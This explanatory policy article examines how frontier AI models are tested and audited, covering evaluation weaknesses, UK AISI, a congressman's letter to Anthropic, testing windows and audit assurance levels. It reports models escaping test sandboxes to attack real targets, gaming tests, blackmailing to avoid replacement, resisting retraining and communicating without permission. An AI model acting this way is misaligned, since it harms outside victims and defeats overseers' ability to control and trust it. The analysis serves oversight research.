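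A bigger limitation is that the institute had to assume the companies' reports were true. When the panel received its evidence on 3 June, Anthropic's models had already attacked real targets during hacking tests in January and April, but nobody had noticed. The six testing indicators also don't cover whether a company watches its tests as they run or checks that test environments are sealed. A company with an undiscovered failure can therefore get the same grade as one with no failure.

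### How much a test can establish

Researchers disagree about how serious the weaknesses in current tests are, but few think a good result proves a model safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews published research and did not involve testing models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The report concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Later evidence supports this, including the cheating that UK AISI measured in July and Anthropic's report that its 5.2 models suspected they were being tested.

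Some of the weaknesses come from test design. In July 2025, researchers at UK AISI criticised many scheming evaluations, which test whether a model secretly pursues its own aims. They wrote that these studies often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated claims. They compared the studies to 1970s research in which scientists who hoped to communicate with apes read too much into a few cases of sign language.

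A control condition is a version of the test that leaves out the supposed cause. Suppose a model blackmails a manager in 30 of 100 runs after learning that he plans to replace it. If it also blackmails him in 28 of 100 runs with no mention of replacement, something in the scenario other than a threat to the model's survival is probably responsible. Running only the first version, even 10,000 times, would measure the blackmail rate more precisely but would not reveal this.

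Transformer interviewed evaluators on both sides of this dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier study of models resisting retraining was among those discussed, objected that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, although the UK AISI researchers had noted that his study had a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote Anthropic's blackmail study, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest. He agreed that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but thought fast exploratory tests would remain necessary because models change so quickly.

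A quick, contrived scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, which is enough reason to investigate. Estimating how often a model will behave that way requires controls and realistic conditions. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer that safety work should examine how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

The problem extends beyond scheming. Harry Mayne, an Oxford doctoral student, reviewed 445 AI evaluations with colleagues, some of them at UK AISI. They found that papers often failed to define what they measured, used weak scoring and claimed more than their evidence supported. In January 2024, Apollo Research wrote that a company that stood to lose a lot of money from a blocked release might challenge the decision in court, and that it thought evaluations could not yet withstand that scrutiny. Independent testers would have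 the same difficulty if they ran the same weak tests.

### What the British institute claims

UK AISI makes fairly modest claims for its own work. In 2024 it wrote that independent tests could check companies' claims, help developers fix weaknesses, improve the science and keep governments informed. It also called such testing a critical part of encouraging companies to make their best efforts on safety. It did not think the tests could certify a system as safe.

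The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the institute's two years of test results as a clear, authoritative picture of what leading systems "can and cannot currently do". Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but the claim about what systems cannot do is too strong, because the institute itself describes some of its published results as a minimum.

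On 12 October 2026 UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it describes as its view on the emerging challenges facing frontier AI organisations. Advice on best practice is not a judgement on a model, since a developer could follow all of it and still miss a dangerous ability, so the publication doesn't appear to replace the institute's 2024 view on certification. The institute still does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye noted in August in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

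The institute has since found models cheating in its own tests, which gives it more reason for caution than it had in 2024.

### Casar's questions to Anthropic

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August to find out more about its incidents. He had no access to the company's records and could work only from its public statements and its reply of 24 August, which came two weeks after his letter. On 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote back that the reply was insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for and, by his account, had not fully answered most of his questions.

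Several of the questions concern the work that people do around automated tests:

- How often in the past year had a model in use inside Anthropic acted outside its authorised container, and whom had the company told?
- What kinds of test did the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's search cover, and were the three incidents the only ones?
- Had anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and was anyone responsible for reading the network logs?

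Software can record every connection a model makes, but the record is no use as a warning unless someone is assigned to read it. Casar pointed to a related failure at OpenAI. The company acknowledged in its own report that an internal team had seen its agents communicating without permission as early as late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody had passed on how significant this was. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get the warning to someone who would act on it.

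Casar was right to ask whether there had been only three incidents, because Anthropic disclosed a fourth later in September. It also published much more about the follow-up experiments he had asked about.

Casar's objection to Anthropic's claim about its safeguards has held up less completely. Anthropic had told him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents, and he replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. Anthropic later made the claim more specific by explaining which filters would have blocked which incidents. But it tested its own filters against its own records, so Congress and the public still have to take its word for the result.

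Publishing the full logs might reveal how the attacks worked or expose the victims' data. Giving them to an outside investigator is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic had already agreed to let METR review the incidents. Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full and to say when it would do so. His letter set a deadline of 15 September for answers, but a company doesn't have to reply to one member of Congress unless a committee issues a subpoena.

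### When companies mark their own work

Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The Index panel found that almost no company has independent checks on its evaluations, which supports his view.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, replies that outside testing helps in some cases but not others. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outsiders can bring expertise and a different perspective, but argues that the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, how people will use it, which risks are of concern and whether the developer has its own experts.

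Skipping outside review for models that seem well below a capability threshold makes sense for small models and minor updates, because skilled evaluators are scarce. But developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how close a model is to the threshold. If those tests underestimate the model, the company will conclude that it needs no outside check when one would be most useful. Developers would have less control over which models outsiders examine if an independent body picked some apparently harmless ones at random.

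Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. The Index survey covered companies' financial ties to their evaluators, shared governance and whether an evaluator depended on them for business. The panel thought that payments offered by OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence. Payment alone doesn't make a review worthless, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. It matters more whether the developer can end the contract after a bad result or stop the tester from publishing. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient even if its contract lets it publish everything.

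### Short testing windows

The best figures on how long outside evaluators get to test a model before release come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of the Index. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5 lasted more than two weeks but no more than three. The testers included government institutes and Microsoft's red team.

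OpenAI's testers had a short testing period but relatively good access. Some received a version without safety filters, and some received a "helpful-only" version, which the company had not trained to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI had asked for both in 2024. It had also asked to be able to train the model further, but the sheet does not list this among the kinds of access OpenAI granted.

Three weeks would be tight for UK AISI's three tiers of testing, and the developer also needs time to respond. If testers find a universal jailbreak on day 18 of 21, the company has three days to fix it and have the fix checked. Otherwise it must delay the launch or release the model with a known weakness.

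Developers reply that automation has made testing faster and that outsiders can start on earlier versions of a model. GPT-5's testers did receive early versions, but none had access for more than three weeks.

Regulation has not settled how long outside evaluators should have access to a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. With more access, evaluators would miss fewer dangers. They could also raise fewer false alarms, because evaluators who can talk to the developer's staff and inspect the model's settings are less likely to mistake a broken test for dangerous behaviour.

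More access also creates security risks. In late 2025, the defence think tank RUSI held three months of workshops with evaluators, red teamers, security specialists and staff of AI companies. The resulting paper, *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), reflects the views of 39 experts and includes a matrix that matches kinds of access with their risks. It records informed opinion rather than measurements, but it includes people from both sides of the argument.

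The main trade-off is between depth of access and security. If an evaluator only sends questions through a company's normal interface, a hack of the evaluator's computers would do little harm, but the evaluator can't learn much about how the model works. An evaluator with a copy of the model's weights could study it closely and train it further, but anyone who stole that copy would have the whole model. Working on the developer's premises allows deep access without moving the weights, but the developer then controls the building, the computers and the accounts.

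### Models that grade models from the same company

Anthropic uses its own models throughout its audits, so a blind spot they share can affect every stage. A biased judge model can still give useful comparisons between two versions of a model, but only if the bias stays the same. A newer model that has learned to write the kind of answer the judge is biased toward will score higher even if its behavior hasn't improved.

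Outside reviewers could check an automated judge's scores without access to the tested model. If a developer gave them the 2,300 sessions from an automated behavioural audit and the judge's instructions, they could score the sessions again with another company's model. If the two judges disagreed on 5 per cent of the sessions, people would have 115 to read, which would take about 19 hours at ten minutes each. Reading another 300 sessions on which the judges agreed would take 50 hours and might reveal mistakes that both had made. The whole check would take one person less than two working weeks.

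One of the Index reviewers objected more broadly that "detection is not prevention", criticising developers who rely on studying a model's internal activity as their main safety method. The objection also applies to a monitor that reads transcripts after a test has finished, since it can't undo an attack. It applies less to a live monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect, such as the one Anthropic built after its incidents.

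### Access that can be withdrawn

UK AISI's temporary loss of access to new models in September showed that voluntary arrangements can fail quickly. The Index panel found a similar weakness in the companies' other promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at certain danger points, and some now consider what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable alternative.

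The main argument for voluntary access is that developers benefit from it. Government testers can use secret information about real threats, and they find weaknesses that a company would rather fix before criminals discover them. The institute's access was restored within weeks. But a developer gains much less from testing when the findings would delay a valuable product than when they reveal a flaw it can repair quietly, so voluntary access is least secure when the results are most important.

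A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would need to set a minimum testing period, because the right to receive a model on the morning of its launch would be of little use. Even then, a developer could release its model elsewhere first. British testers would then have to examine a model already in use abroad, which British hackers could probably reach.

### Evaluators inside the companies

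In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This remedy best fits the gaps the reviewers found, because evaluators inside a company can see how staff use a model before release, which the Index panel thought developers neglected, and can look at the kinds of records Casar asked for.

OpenAI's first projects give some idea of the cost. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there, or 24 months of work in total. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee at the American centre, that work would cost about $700,000 before computing costs. The three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack did 18 days of work in total, less than a twenty-fifth as much.

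Hosting a team of evaluators would cost little for a company like OpenAI, but finding the people may be hard. If five developers each hosted a team of six all year, they would need 30 evaluators, slightly more than CAISI could pay for with its whole $10 million budget. Many people with the right skills already work for the developers, the institutes or the few organisations that do this kind of work.

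An embedded team also needs to be able to choose which records it reviews, including some from tests that nobody considers a problem, and to talk to employees without a manager present. It needs to publish a list of what the company refused to show it.

Working closely with a company for months could make evaluators less independent, particularly if they hope to be invited back or hired. Changing the team regularly would help, although each new group would need time to learn how the company's systems work. A team that leaves after a fixed period, such as four months, may also never see the next model, and the company may change its tests in the meantime.

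### What auditors could check

Evaluators measure what a model does, while auditors check whether a company did what it claimed. An auditor might confirm that staff ran every test in the company's published rules, that the scores in the system card match the original records, and that the right people approved the release. Auditors don't need to be expert jailbreakers to do this, so audits could draw on a larger group of professionals than evaluations can.

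Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, includes independent audits. Like the equivalent laws in California and New York, it also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. The Index panel welcomed the audits but warned that they would matter only if the state enforced them rigorously and did not let them become a formality.

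Auditors may miss problems if they check only whether a company ran its required tests. For example, an auditor who confirmed only that Anthropic had run its required hacking tests would have found nothing wrong in early 2026.

The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The American agencies' ten practices of 16 October are voluntary too. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors, drills and a scale for rating severity among the preparations for an incident. According to The Vanguard USA, the auditors assess how a company controls its agents, monitors them and detects incidents. An auditor following these practices would examine the parts of the process that failed in July.

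*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that companies also employ their own auditors, partly because models can cause harm before release through misuse by staff, theft or their own actions. Internal auditors in other industries usually report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. They can see confidential material without any new security risk, and they remain after an outside team has left. OpenAI might have understood its agents' unauthorised messages sooner if the team that saw them in May had been able to report to such a group. But internal auditors are still employees, so employing them doesn't fully answer the complaint that companies mark their own work.

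### Levels of assurance

Ordinary audits provide either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor mainly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then reports finding nothing to suggest that the company's claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to say that the claim is right in all important respects. Published proposals for AI audits extend these levels into a range, from a time-limited review of one system to continuous checking that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors.

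The difference matters for a claim such as "our hacking tests have no internet access". The staff times below are illustrative.

| Level | What the auditor does | Access needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance | Reads the set-up documents and interviews two engineers | Documents and staff | 2 days |
| Reasonable assurance | Tries to connect to the internet from 40 test environments and checks past network logs | Test environments and logs | 30 days |
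| Continuous checking | Watches a live record of network traffic that the company can't edit | Permanent link to the company's systems | At least one full-time post |

A limited review would have missed the fault at Irregular, because both companies believed that the tests were sealed. A reasonable-assurance audit would probably have found it if the auditor had tried the faulty environment. If only one of 200 environments had the fault, a random sample of 40 would have a one-in-five chance of including it. The auditor would do better to check every environment with a short program and spend the remaining time on the logs.

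Of the three, only continuous checking protects against a company that closes the connection before the auditor arrives and reopens it afterwards. It is also the most intrusive, since the auditor's own systems would become a target for anyone wanting to learn about the company's tests.

Some claims may be impossible for any auditor to verify for now. An auditor can check records to confirm that a model succeeded in 30 of 400 test runs, but the claim that the model cannot help anyone build a new biological weapon covers everything that people might do with it. More staff and better access would improve the evidence for that claim, but UK AISI's reason for not certifying models would still apply. An audit report should therefore state which claims it covers, so that readers don't take a well-documented testing process as proof that the model is safe.

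### Accrediting the testers

In their November 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose certifying evaluators. UK AISI would help write the requirements for testing AI used in sensitive areas such as critical national infrastructure, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. Government departments could then buy from a list of approved suppliers, and private customers could use the certificate as a sign of quality.

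This could increase the number of competent evaluators, which the other remedies depend on. It could also reduce firms' reliance on a few AI developers, because a firm with public contracts can better afford to lose a developer's business. But certification would show that a firm can do good work, not that it had enough time or access on a particular job.

The plan would also take up some of the institute's staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the government would have to widen the institute's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. At IFP's American rate, the government's £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance would pay for about 41 technical employees for one year, fewer than half as many as UK AISI already employs.
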